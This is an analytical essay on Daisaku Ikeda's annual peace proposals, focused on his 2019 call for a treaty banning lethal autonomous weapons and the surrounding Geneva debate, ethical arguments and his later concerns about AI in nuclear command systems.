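# Daisaku Ikeda's peace proposals and the call to ban lethal autonomous weapons

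## Ikeda, his annual proposals and the weapons debate before 2019

Daisaku Ikeda (1928–2023) was a Japanese Buddhist leader. Every 26 January from 1983 to 2022, he published a long essay on world affairs with recommendations to governments and the United Nations. In his 2019 essay, he called for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which campaigners call killer robots. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human decisions. Governments had by then discussed them in Geneva for almost five years without starting to negotiate a treaty. Ikeda's thinking about autonomous weapons grew out of his work on nuclear disarmament, which had occupied most of his public life.

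Ikeda joined the Soka Gakkai, a lay movement that follows the thirteenth-century Buddhist priest Nichiren, in 1947, two years after his eldest brother died in the fighting in Burma. He became its president in 1960 and, in 1975, the founding president of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the movement's worldwide association. The Soka Gakkai claims 8.27 million member households in Japan. Researchers estimate that it has between 2.5 and 4 million active members there, or two to three per cent of the population. Ikeda founded the political party Komeito in 1964. He announced a formal separation of party and movement in 1970, but scholars still describe strong links between them. Komeito was part of Japan's governing coalition when he published his 2019 proposal.

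Critics have objected to the movement's aggressive recruiting in earlier decades and to what they see as a personality cult around Ikeda. The Nichiren Shoshu priesthood expelled the movement in 1991, and a French parliamentary commission classed it as a cult in 1995.

### What a peace proposal is

Ikeda's peace proposals began with a ten-point plan for nuclear disarmament, which he sent to a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament in 1978. He sent a second paper to another such session in 1982 and started the annual series the next year, as he recalled in *Toward an Era of Human Rights* (2018). Each annual proposal marks the anniversary of SGI's founding. SGI gained consultative status with the UN's Department of Public Information in 1981 and registered with the Economic and Social Council in 1983, according to Ikeda's *Universal Respect for Human Dignity* (2016). Organisations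 accredited in this way can attend UN meetings and submit statements but cannot vote.

The proposals have two audiences, the United Nations and SGI's several million members. The library of Soka University of America, which Ikeda founded, notes in *Denuclearization, Nuclear Disarmament* that the proposals have been presented to the UN. Governments do not have to respond to them. SGI's introduction to Ikeda's *The Global Solidarity of Youth* (2017) describes the series as a guide for the organisation's work at the UN and for the activities of local Soka Gakkai groups around the world.

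A typical proposal runs to about twenty pages and has two parts. In the first, Ikeda diagnoses what is wrong with the world, drawing on Buddhist parables and his conversations with scholars and statesmen. In the second, he makes requests, some of them quite technical. In *A Shared Pledge for a More Humane Future*, Ikeda (2015) asked heads of government to attend that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He also proposed a standing commission to see that the treaty's parties carried out their duty to disarm. The distinction between the two parts matters when tracing how he came to autonomous weapons, because when a weapon appears only in the first part, Ikeda treats it as a symptom of a larger problem and makes no specific request about it.

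### The weapons and the forum

Soka Gakkai International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a statement that restates Ikeda's position, defines these weapons as systems that can select targets and apply force to them without human control or meaningful oversight. Most definitions in the Geneva debate are similar, though states have argued over nearly every word.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person, perhaps on another continent, watches the screen, chooses the target and fires. The definition depends on who makes that choice rather than on the type of aircraft, since the same drone could search for targets and strike them by itself if it ran different software. A landmine is harder to classify because it also kills without anyone deciding to kill at that moment, and some lawyers regard it as a crude ancestor of the autonomous weapon. But an ordinary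 mine stays where soldiers laid it and explodes under whatever presses on it. It does not search an area or compare what it detects with a stored description of a target.

The debate takes place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states negotiate separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members first held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2017 they moved the discussions to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all member states and meets for a week or two each year.

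CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. This makes the United States, Russia and China, which all belong to the convention, more willing to discuss weapons there, because nobody can outvote them. But it also makes bans harder to agree. In the 1990s, CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated outside the convention and concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, without the major military powers. A similar group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. In *Value Creation for Global Change* (2014), Ikeda praised both treaties as examples of what non-governmental organisations could achieve.

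Any state can block decisions in the CCW, a problem SGI also knew from nuclear diplomacy. In 2015 SGI joined Christian, Jewish, Muslim and other groups in asking for talks on a nuclear ban in a forum "open to all states and blockable by none". Ikeda quoted the passage in January 2016.

### Where the talks stood in January 2019

Supporters of a ban had their best moment in April 2018, when the GGE met for the first time that year. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the delegates that more states had spoken that day for a legally binding instrument and a ban than for any other concrete outcome. Austria and the African group had just declared their support. Human Rights Watch also noted that AI researchers had threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research institute, over a project with an arms manufacturer, and that KAIST had promptly disowned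 any work on lethal autonomous weapons. It added that thousands of Google employees had protested against an AI project with the US military.

Human Rights Watch argued from these episodes that states should treat public revulsion at a weapon as a ground for prohibiting it. The argument rests on the Martens Clause, a provision of international humanitarian law (the rules on conduct in war) that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. But two protests by technical specialists are weak evidence of a public conscience, and the Google employees were objecting to a project that nobody had yet shown to involve autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch itself said only that the company had been asked to clarify whether the project involved them.

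The organisation also held that requiring "meaningful human control" amounted to the same thing as a ban. If a person must truly control every use of force, a weapon that chooses its targets alone is unlawful without any further rule. As the campaigners acknowledged, whether the two are equivalent depends on how strictly one reads "meaningful". If a commander sends a weapon into a particular valley for one hour and leaves it to find the tanks there, one government may call that control and another may not, and both could sign a text containing the phrase.

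According to the campaign, twenty-six states had called for a ban by the end of the April meeting. They included China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of such weapons, not their development. Japan was not on the list. Its government had said that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, but this pledge covered only Japan's own conduct.

In May 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a disarmament agenda in which he offered to help states develop new measures, including legally binding ones, to keep humans in control of the use of force. Autonomous weapons were a small part of the agenda. Ikeda's *Toward a New Era of Peace and Disarmament* (2019) drew mainly on its comparison between military budgets, which had passed 1.7 trillion dollars a year, and the world's humanitarian needs, which would have cost about one-eightieth of that to meet.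 In September the European Parliament passed a resolution urging the European Union and its member governments to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban. The resolution did not bind those governments, and France and Germany had been promoting a political declaration instead of a treaty.

Human Rights Watch had asked for a negotiating mandate in November 2018 and a finished protocol by the end of 2019. At their November meeting, the CCW's members agreed only to continue the expert talks. This was always the likely result, because the CCW works by consensus and a few states can block a proposal even when many others speak in favour of it. The campaigners had told the April meeting that some of the governments advising patience were the ones rushing to field weapons with more autonomy.

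### How Ikeda came to the subject

Ikeda came to the issue of autonomous weapons through his criticism of drones. In January 2014, a few months before the first Geneva meeting, he used the centenary of the First World War to describe a century in which armies had learned to kill from increasingly far away and with decreasing regard for who died. He placed nuclear weapons and remotely operated drones at the end of this trend. He wrote that a drone strike on a suspected terrorist is an execution without a trial, carried out in the expectation that bystanders will die too. In his view, both weapons came from an "eliminationist attitude", a refusal to let those judged to be enemies continue to exist.

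He did not mention autonomous weapons in that text. His objection to drones does not depend on how autonomous they are and would apply equally to a sniper with the same orders.

Ikeda turned to robotic weapons in a published dialogue with Kevin Clements, a peace scholar from New Zealand and secretary-general of the Toda Institute, a research body Ikeda had founded. Soka Gakkai International dates the passage to 2014. Ikeda warned that once robotic weapons receive the command to attack, they go on killing automatically, "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse". He added that possessing them rests on the same logic as possessing nuclear weapons, which is to annihilate assumed enemies completely, without distinguishing between civilians and combatants.

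The remark about conscience is new and concerns autonomy itself. Unlike a machine, a drone pilot can feel remorse or hold fire. The comparison with nuclear weapons is more doubtful. A nuclear bomb dropped on a city cannot spare the civilians in it, whereas governments reluctant to regulate autonomous weapons often argue that more precise targeting would reduce civilian deaths. They may be wrong, but showing this would require evidence about how the weapons perform, which an analogy with Hiroshima does not provide.

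It is less clear what he asked for at the time. Soka Gakkai International says his concern led him to call for the prompt creation of an international framework prohibiting the development and deployment of such weapons, but the passage it quotes from the dialogue is a warning and contains no such request. If the organisation's account is right, Ikeda wanted a ban about five years before he called for one in a peace proposal.

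In his January 2015 proposal, Ikeda named LAWS, or "killer robots", noted that the UN had opened a debate on them, and wrote that the world stood "at the threshold of the full-scale automation of war". This is the earliest mention of autonomous weapons in the proposals from 2014 onwards. It takes up two sentences in the part of the text that diagnoses problems. Just before it, Ikeda contrasts the old aim of war as the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz defined it, to make an opponent accept one's will, with a newer aim of eliminating the opponent. He turns next to hate speech, which he regards as a civilian form of the same impulse.

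He then asked governments to act in three fields: displaced people, nuclear weapons and a sustainable global society. A reader could easily have missed his remarks on robotic weapons. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle, reporting at the time, named displaced persons and nuclear proliferation as the proposal's two main concerns.

Ikeda's 2016 proposal no longer mentioned autonomous weapons or drones. Its disarmament section covered nuclear weapons and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional arms. Among conventional arms, he worried most about small arms, because they are easy to carry and operate and so make it easier for armed groups to use children as soldiers. Over the following two years, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was negotiated and adopted. Ikeda had sought this outcome for decades, and his 2017 and 2018 proposals both discuss the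 nuclear ban in their opening pages.

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) says it joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018. That October it made two statements on these weapons to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and, unlike the CCW, can adopt a resolution by majority vote. The success of the nuclear ban treaty may help to explain the timing, though neither Ikeda nor SGI says so. A coalition of smaller states and campaigners had obtained the treaty over the opposition of the nuclear powers, and SGI had worked with the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the effort.

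## The 2019 proposal: what it asked for and how it argued

On 26 January 2019, three months after SGI's two statements to the First Committee, Ikeda issued a peace proposal with five requests. In the third, he called for a legally binding instrument prohibiting "all lethal autonomous weapon systems". He had previously discussed these weapons in the part of his proposal that described problems, not in the requests. Of the other four requests, two concerned nuclear weapons, one asked for a UN representative on water, and one asked universities to do more for the UN's development goals.

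### The request

Ikeda wanted governments to convene a negotiating conference promptly and soon adopt a treaty "comprehensively prohibiting the development and use of these systems". This went further than the interfaith statement SGI had helped bring before the First Committee in October, which called only for substantive discussions about such a treaty.

Ikeda addressed the appeal to states already calling for a ban, to states such as Japan that had said they would not develop the weapons, and to the organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but not to the states developing them. Sympathetic governments and campaigners had also made up the coalitions behind the landmine and cluster-munition treaties, but Ikeda did not say whether he was willing to proceed without the military powers. Human Rights Watch had asked for a new protocol to the CCW, while Ikeda asked for a conference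 without specifying whether it should meet under the CCW, which requires consensus, or outside it.

Ikeda said nothing about verification, though inspectors would find a ban on autonomy hard to check because a lawful drone and a prohibited one may differ only in their software.

He did not define the weapons either. Some weapons in service in 2019 met the usual definition, which also appears in the reference entry *Warfare* (2026). The US Navy's Phalanx gun detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft by itself, because an attack at that speed leaves a crew too little time to react. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin had already listed Phalanx and the Patriot missile system as existing autonomous weapons. Ikeda wrote that nobody had yet deployed LAWS, so he presumably had a narrower class in mind. If "all"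 includes a gun that protects a ship from missiles, many navies would refuse the treaty for that reason alone.

### Security and humanitarian law

Ikeda's first argument is that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for military action. A government that can fight without sending people risks fewer deaths on its own side, so it has less reason to hesitate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, mentions studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems instead of human troops. But remotely piloted drones also replace troops, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who accepts the threshold argument, points out in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that it applies to robotic weapons in general.

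One version of the argument applies only to autonomous weapons. A drone fleet needs crews, who can refuse to take part in a war they think unjust. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, rejects the human-dignity case for a ban but grants that perfectly obedient machines would remove this obstacle to war.

Well before he lists his requests in the 2019 proposal, Ikeda recalls that the states which adopted the Geneva Conventions in 1949 declared that they hoped never to have to apply them. He compares their intention with the Buddhist story of Angulimāla, a murderer whom the Buddha persuades to stop killing and then sends to comfort a woman in a difficult labour. On this view, humanitarian law exists to save lives and its rules are only a minimum, and people who forget this will defend any act the rules do not explicitly forbid. Ikeda concludes that battles without direct human control would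 endanger the spirit of the law, whether or not they broke its rules.

He does not explain how, but two legal scholars, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), have since offered an explanation in *Programmed to Obey*. They point out that humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but never requires them to. A machine programmed to attack lawful targets would attack every time the law allowed it. The scholars assume for the sake of argument that the machine obeys the law better than soldiers do, so their objection would still apply however much the technology improved.

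Ikeda relies on the UN's disarmament agenda for his argument about unpredictability. Armies had used automated weapons before, from the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War to landmines, but the agenda warned that AI might cause weapons to perform "unanticipated or unexplainable actions". Ikeda leaves out a step, presumably that commanders cannot lawfully use a weapon if they cannot foresee what it will do. This is a good reason to prohibit poorly understood systems but a weak reason to prohibit all autonomous weapons, since a gun that fires at anything approaching a ship above a certain speed is quite predictable. Ikeda also complains that machines carry out an order to attack without hesitation, which is almost the opposite fault. A weapon could have both faults if it identified targets erratically and then attacked them inflexibly, but engineers could fix the first without fixing the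 second.

Finally, Ikeda reports a growing concern that the first deployment of lethal autonomous weapons would transform world security as much as the arrival of nuclear weapons did. If one state's deployment forces its rivals to follow, governments have to act before anyone deploys. He offers no evidence that the change would be that large, and later in the same section he says the two kinds of weapon differ in nature. The comparison also makes his treaty look harder to achieve, because the greater the advantage a state expects from these weapons, the less willing it will be to give them up. Sparrow concedes that such states will ask whether the ethical case is worth the military sacrifice.

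### The ethical disconnect

Ikeda thought the ethical problem with fully autonomous weapons was in some ways graver than the military threat. Drones had already created what he called a physical disconnect, in which the people directing an attack are far from the people under attack. Fully autonomous weapons would add an "ethical disconnect", because whoever ordered an attack would take no part in the fighting. This is the most distinctive part of his case, but his synopsis of the proposal omits it and keeps the points about world security, the threshold for military action and humanitarian law.

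He explains the idea through two episodes from the memoirs of Richard von Weizsäcker, the first president of reunified Germany, whom he had met in 1991. As a young infantryman, Weizsäcker took part in the German siege of Leningrad. On a night march, his column sensed another silent column coming the other way and realised it was Russian. Both sides had to keep calm, and they felt their way past each other unharmed. Weizsäcker wrote that the men were supposed to kill each other but "would have preferred to embrace each other".

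The other episode was in 1973, on his first visit to the Soviet Union as a member of the West German parliament. He went to the Leningrad cemetery where victims of the siege are buried. That evening, his hosts asked him to speak at a banquet, and he told them that he had been one of the besiegers. The room fell silent. He said that he and his comrades had known how much the city was suffering, and that he had come to help spare later generations the same experience. The mood gradually became warm. Ikeda visited the cemetery a year later and mentioned it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who had been in the city during the siege. Ikeda says that this led the two of them to talk frankly.

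Ikeda then asks whether any of this could happen in a war fought by autonomous weapons. He does not set the argument out step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. People who fight can recognise their enemies as human. This sometimes leads them to hold back, and afterwards it can lead them to remorse and reconciliation.
2. These possibilities are worth protecting, even where the law would have allowed the killing.
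3. A fully autonomous weapon removes the person in whom they could arise.
4. States should therefore prohibit such weapons.

| | Soldier | Drone operator | Fully autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the enemy as human | Meets people who share the same danger | Watches people on a screen, in safety | Compares sensor data with a description of a target |
| Holding back | Can decide not to fire at a lawful target | Can decide not to fire at a lawful target | Holds fire only where its program provides for it |
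| Remorse | Possible, about a particular person or place | Possible, about people seen on the screen | Impossible for the machine; possible for the commander, who may never learn whom it killed |
| Later reconciliation | Former enemies can meet and speak of a common experience | Former enemies can meet, but only one side was in danger | Nobody from the attacking side was there; commanders and politicians can still apologise |

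Autonomy makes the biggest difference to whether someone can hold back, because a drone operator can still do so as well as a soldier can. Drones have already done much of the damage to reconciliation, since an operator who served in a war from another continent could not easily have given Weizsäcker's speech.

Remorse depends less on closeness than Ikeda implies. Renic and Schwarz (2023) open *Crimes of Dispassion* with Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could feel the same guilt. But the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote to Eatherly in 1959, feared that technology was turning people into parts of a machine who do harm indirectly and without knowing it. An officer who never finds out what the weapon did is in that position.

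Weizsäcker's stories are also less one-sided than Ikeda's use of them. The columns on the night march had a selfish reason to keep quiet, because a close fight in the dark would have killed men on both sides. Human soldiers also carried out the siege, and by Weizsäcker's own account they knew what the city was suffering. The siege still lasted more than two years, and hundreds of thousands of civilians died, most of them from hunger. The fellow feeling that spared some men on a road did not lift the blockade. The stories support the modest claim that soldiers sometimes hold back and that some of them later work for peace, but leave open how much that is worth.

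### Ikeda's replies in April 2019

Ikeda returned to the subject in April in an interview with the news agency IDN-InDepthNews, *Eminent Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear Weapons and Killer Robots* (2019). The expert group had met in Geneva in March without concrete progress. In January he had asked whether complicated feelings towards an enemy could arise in a war of AI-controlled weapons. He now said there would be "no chance" of this, and added that autonomous weapons would drastically limit the possibilities for reconciliation after a war.

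Ikeda also addressed an argument made in Geneva by governments reluctant to accept a ban, that more precise targeting would reduce civilian casualties. He replied that this reflected the mentality behind efforts to build "clean" and "smart" nuclear weapons, and that distinguishing good autonomous weapons from bad ones would be a serious mistake.

This responds more to the people making the argument than to the argument itself. A "clean" nuclear weapon was one with less radioactive fallout. As with Ikeda's earlier nuclear comparison, a bomb that destroys a city is a poor guide to a weapon that might hit a single tank. The comparison works better as a warning that leaders may use a weapon more readily if they believe it is clean. Many small strikes can kill more people than one large strike that leaders are too afraid to order.

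Ikeda could have made a stronger reply to the precision objection, which is that an army can have precision without autonomy. A speaker in the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argued that new technology gives armed forces an unprecedented ability to protect civilians, provided that they invest in showing human decision-makers what surrounds a target. If better sensors and displays provide most of that benefit, the objection supports giving the person who decides better equipment and offers little reason to remove that person. The objection still has force where events move too fast for anyone to decide.

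The other objection was that states cannot easily ban weapons that nobody has deployed. Ikeda cited the 1995 protocol in which CCW members prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them. This precedent refutes the claim that such a ban is impossible, but the protocol is narrower than the treaty he wanted. It prohibits states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not from developing them. It also covers one device with one recognisable purpose, whereas autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Arkin instead cites Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow to suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons would be unenforceable.

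### Fear, anger and mercy

Arkin's main argument challenges Ikeda's belief that human presence restrains war. In his view, "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, frustration or a wish for revenge, and have done so throughout history despite better laws and training. A robot need not have these emotions. Because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold fire until its target is confirmed, where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It can also be free of the human tendency to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that if robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them.

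Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, describes his laboratory's work as "baby-steps", tested only in simulation. He expects success in narrow situations, but not soon or easily. He supports a moratorium on deployment until the weapons can meet international standards, and says he is not averse to an outright ban, though he considers the call for one premature.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz dispute the premise that dispassion makes killing more moral. They point out that some of the worst episodes in history involved systematic killing, and argue that autonomous weapons reproduce the same moral dangers. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on their work and adds a worry about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement in people who leave such decisions to machines. These are reasons to doubt that dispassion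 guarantees moral conduct, but they do not show that a machine restricted to lawful targets would kill more civilians than frightened young soldiers would, which is an empirical question.

Arkin and Ikeda are partly concerned with different victims. Arkin wants to save civilians, but the men who passed each other on the road in the dark were soldiers, whom their enemies could legally kill, so a robot that did everything Arkin wants could still have opened fire on them.

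Zając examines the dignity-based arguments against autonomous weapons and finds that only the absence of mercy holds up as a separate objection, and that it is too weak to justify a global ban. His example is General Ulysses Grant, who saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge from Richmond in 1865 and did not have the heart to turn his artillery on them. Grant's men had to fight those troops again within the week. A general can estimate such risks, but a private who spares an enemy usually cannot, and may risk his comrades' lives without asking them. Zając adds that robots, having no lives to protect, could take more risks than soldiers to capture enemies instead of killing them.

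The calculation assumes that the merciful side is fighting for something good. The Germans on the night march belonged to an invading army, so nothing worth having was lost when they held their fire. The Russians are the harder case, because they let through men who were helping to starve a city. People who write instructions for a weapon cannot assume that only just armies will use it. This is a better reason to value soldiers' reluctance than how moving any single story is.

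Shany and Shereshevsky defend mercy on other grounds. They cite George Orwell, who did not shoot at an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War partly because the man was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted that he was also a poor shot. Shany and Shereshevsky care less about the motive than about the fact that a person can always decide not to pull the trigger, for good reasons or for none, so the outcome stays open until the last moment. They therefore don't have to show that compassion outweighs cruelty over a whole war, but they also can't promise that fewer people will die.

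### Respect for the enemy

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. Sparrow's answer, one of the most careful, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war, whatever we do to other people must be aimed at them as persons. When a robot decides to attack, nobody seems to have considered the victim. This is very close to the ethical disconnect Ikeda describes.

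Sparrow then raises a difficulty that Ikeda does not address. A robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the victims and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates does not know who will die, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons allow enough of a relationship, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon does not. Applied strictly, Ikeda's argument would condemn much long-range warfare. He might have accepted that, but it goes much further than what he asked for.

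Sparrow responds by appealing to convention. He argues that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings, as with the treatment of enemy corpses, and that most people feel that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for human life. He concludes that this justifies a treaty, but admits that it leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", since public feeling can change. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response to *Robots and Respect*, call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They add that where an army could permissibly send soldiers, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is compatible with respect.

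### A total ban or human control

The wrong Ikeda describes is that nobody who could hold back takes part in the attack, so requiring such a person in every attack would remove it. Shany and Shereshevsky reach this conclusion from much the same starting point. They call for meaningful human control, which they define as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging its target. Designing or launching the weapon does not count. Their definition suits the night march, where the restraint came from the men who met on the road, not from whoever had sent them. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross also treats human agency as a central ethical concern, but uses it to argue for limits on autonomy.

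In practice, a strict rule of this kind would come close to a ban. Sparrow notes that a weapon that has to consult an operator loses speed and the ability to work where communications fail, two of the main military advantages of autonomy. The campaigners' view that the two demands are equivalent therefore has some merit, as long as the control is real.

Ikeda's reasoning and Article 36's proposal differ over weapons aimed at objects. The ethical disconnect gives no reason to prohibit a gun that destroys incoming missiles, because the gun kills nobody whom a soldier might have spared. *War criminality* (2022), by the British disarmament group Article 36, proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used under meaningful human control and those that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles. Ikeda's reasoning would also rule out weapons that target crewed vehicles such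 as tanks, because they kill the people inside.

They also differ over development. A laboratory that builds an autonomous weapon has not yet isolated anyone from an attack. To justify banning its work, Ikeda needs a further premise, either that armies with such weapons will use them under pressure or that rivals will race to match them. That premise may well be true, but it comes from his arguments about world security, which he supported much less.

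## Nuclear disarmament and AI in the proposals of 2019 to 2022

Ikeda often compared autonomous weapons with nuclear ones because he had inherited the cause of nuclear abolition from his mentor Josei Toda, the second president of the Soka Gakkai. On 8 September 1957, a month after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, Toda addressed 50,000 young members in a stadium in Yokohama. In his *Declaration Calling for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons*, he said that he wanted to go further than the movement against nuclear tests and "rip out the claws that lie hidden" in the weapons. He added that anyone who used them should be sentenced to death, whatever their nationality.

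Toda's call for executions is surprising in a Buddhist plea for the right to live. Ikeda (2021), in *Value Creation in a Time of Crisis*, explained that Toda had chosen provocative language to show that it was evil to possess nuclear weapons as well as to use them. In 1957, when Toda gave the speech, the United States was describing its new hydrogen bombs as clean, according to *Background*, an account of the declaration on a website about Toda. This may explain why Ikeda, in April 2019, compared precise autonomous weapons with "clean" nuclear ones.

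### The "real enemy"

In his 2019 proposal, Ikeda wrote that the real enemy was the thinking that permits nuclear weapons to exist, rather than the weapons themselves or the states that own them. He described this thinking as a readiness to annihilate other people when they seem threatening or stand in the way. He cited the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had described "peacelessness" as an illness that nobody should assume they are free of. Ikeda gave the rapid development of autonomous weapons as a reason to work harder at curing it.

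The idea that the enemy is a way of thinking is an awkward basis for a treaty about a particular weapon. A ban would remove the weapon but not the thinking, and people who wanted to annihilate their neighbours have done so with machetes.

In his 2021 proposal, Ikeda tells the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the American atomic bomb project to deter Nazi Germany from using such a bomb. After the general in charge told him that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, Rotblat resigned, the only scientist to do so before the bomb was finished. Many years later, he and Ikeda agreed that states looked for reasons to keep nuclear weapons because the weapons already existed, not because states needed them.

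If that is right, the thinking encourages weapons and weapons also encourage the thinking, so there is a good reason to prohibit a weapon before anyone has an arsenal to defend. Ikeda did not apply this point to autonomous weapons, though it would have supported a ban better than his claim that their arrival would matter as much as that of nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear ban as a model

In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Ikeda called it a forerunner of the kind of disarmament law he hoped to see, and saw it as part of the same tradition as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Supporters of these treaties had argued more from the harm to people than from the balance of forces between states. Governments had prepared the case against nuclear weapons at three conferences in 2013 and 2014, where they concluded that nobody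 could cope with the emergency after a nuclear explosion, that its effects would cross borders, and that its indirect effects would fall most heavily on the poor. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki pressed for a ban, together with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which SGI had partnered with from the beginning.

No nuclear-armed state joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). In *Toward Our Shared Future*, Ikeda (2020) argued that a treaty could still change the world's direction, and his main example was the NPT. Only 47 states had ratified it when it entered into force in March 1970, but over the following decades many governments that had considered building nuclear weapons decided not to, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. He also quoted Merav Datan and Jürgen Scheffran, who had helped to draft an earlier model treaty. They saw the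 TPNW as both the ideal, because no nuclear-armed state has signed it, and the real, "because it exists". A year later he added the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as examples, and pointed out that states had destroyed more than 90 per cent of declared chemical stockpiles.

These precedents are weak evidence that a treaty can succeed when the strongest states boycott it. As Ikeda had recounted in 2019, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed the NPT's draft text, because they wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. The United States and Russia, which had the largest chemical weapons stockpiles, likewise destroyed them as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention and under international inspection.

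The biological weapons convention is a closer match for a ban on autonomous weapons. It has no inspectorate, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for most of the time between joining the convention and its own collapse. An explanatory note printed with the 2021 proposal nonetheless credits the convention with deterring the acquisition of biological weapons for over forty years. Inspectors looking for nuclear weapons can measure fissile material, but they would have nothing similar to look for in a drone's software.

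The humanitarian case against nuclear weapons applies only in part to autonomous weapons. A weapon that picks out one tank does not overwhelm a country's hospitals or poison its neighbours. In 2021 Ikeda wrote that climate change and COVID-19 resembled nuclear weapons in all the respects the three conferences had identified, but he did not say this of autonomous weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons in 2019 also had no equivalent of the Hiroshima survivors, and the most vivid testimony Ikeda cited came from a German soldier who remembered an attack that did not take place.

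The two bans also differ in what members give up. Ikeda cited a count by Norwegian People's Aid, a partner of the nuclear campaign, which found that 155 states already followed policies in line with the TPNW, so most of them would have given up very little by joining. Autonomous weapons are likely to be far cheaper than nuclear ones, so some of the same states may want them. This would make it harder to persuade states to accept a ban, but a ban they did accept would restrain more countries.

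The analogy is most helpful on procedure and timing. Smaller states had negotiated a nuclear ban treaty without the great powers, and if Ikeda was right that nobody had deployed lethal autonomous weapons, states would not have to wait for anyone to dismantle them before agreeing to a ban.

### The 2020 proposal: AI in nuclear command

The NPT's parties planned to hold their five-yearly review conference in New York in spring 2020. That January, Ikeda asked them to seek consensus on the dangers of cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems and of using AI in their operation, and to begin work on prohibiting both.

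He was more insistent about cyberattacks, asking for immediate action, while on AI he asked that deliberations begin. An intruder might interfere with early-warning systems, communications or the missiles themselves, and in the worst case cause a launch. The forum he chose included the five nuclear powers that belong to the NPT, all of which had stayed out of the TPNW. But NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so he again needed the agreement of the states with the most to lose.

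Ikeda took much of his reasoning about AI from a report that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in May 2019. SIPRI's researchers explained that nuclear-armed states might want AI because it does not get tired or frightened and can work in places that are hard on people, such as deep water and the polar regions. They also thought that relying on it could make nuclear forces less stable.

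Deterrence depends on how each side reads the other's intentions. If a government relies on AI systems that are hard to understand, its rivals will find its behaviour harder to predict and may assume the worst. The researchers recalled how much effort the superpowers had put into studying each other's forces during the Cold War, and how often their officers had met. Ikeda added that it was these meetings that had really made prediction possible. He showed the same faith in encounters between enemies when he wrote about Richard von Weizsäcker.

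Ikeda warns that AI would make it impossible to perceive an adversary's intentions, but in the next sentence he says only that it would make them increasingly difficult to predict. The weaker claim is the plausible one, since governments could still judge intentions from speeches, troop movements and diplomats.

Ikeda also worried about false information. During the Cold War, computers reported incoming missiles that did not exist, and the people watching the screens distrusted the reports. The best known, whom Ikeda does not name, is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of an American attack to be a false alarm. Ikeda thought that rapid adoption of AI would leave nuclear systems more exposed to errors and to data falsified by an attacker. He does not consider whether AI might catch some false alarms that a tired officer would miss. The historical record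 is also bound to be biased towards human judgement, because one wrong decision might have started a nuclear war that left nobody to record it.

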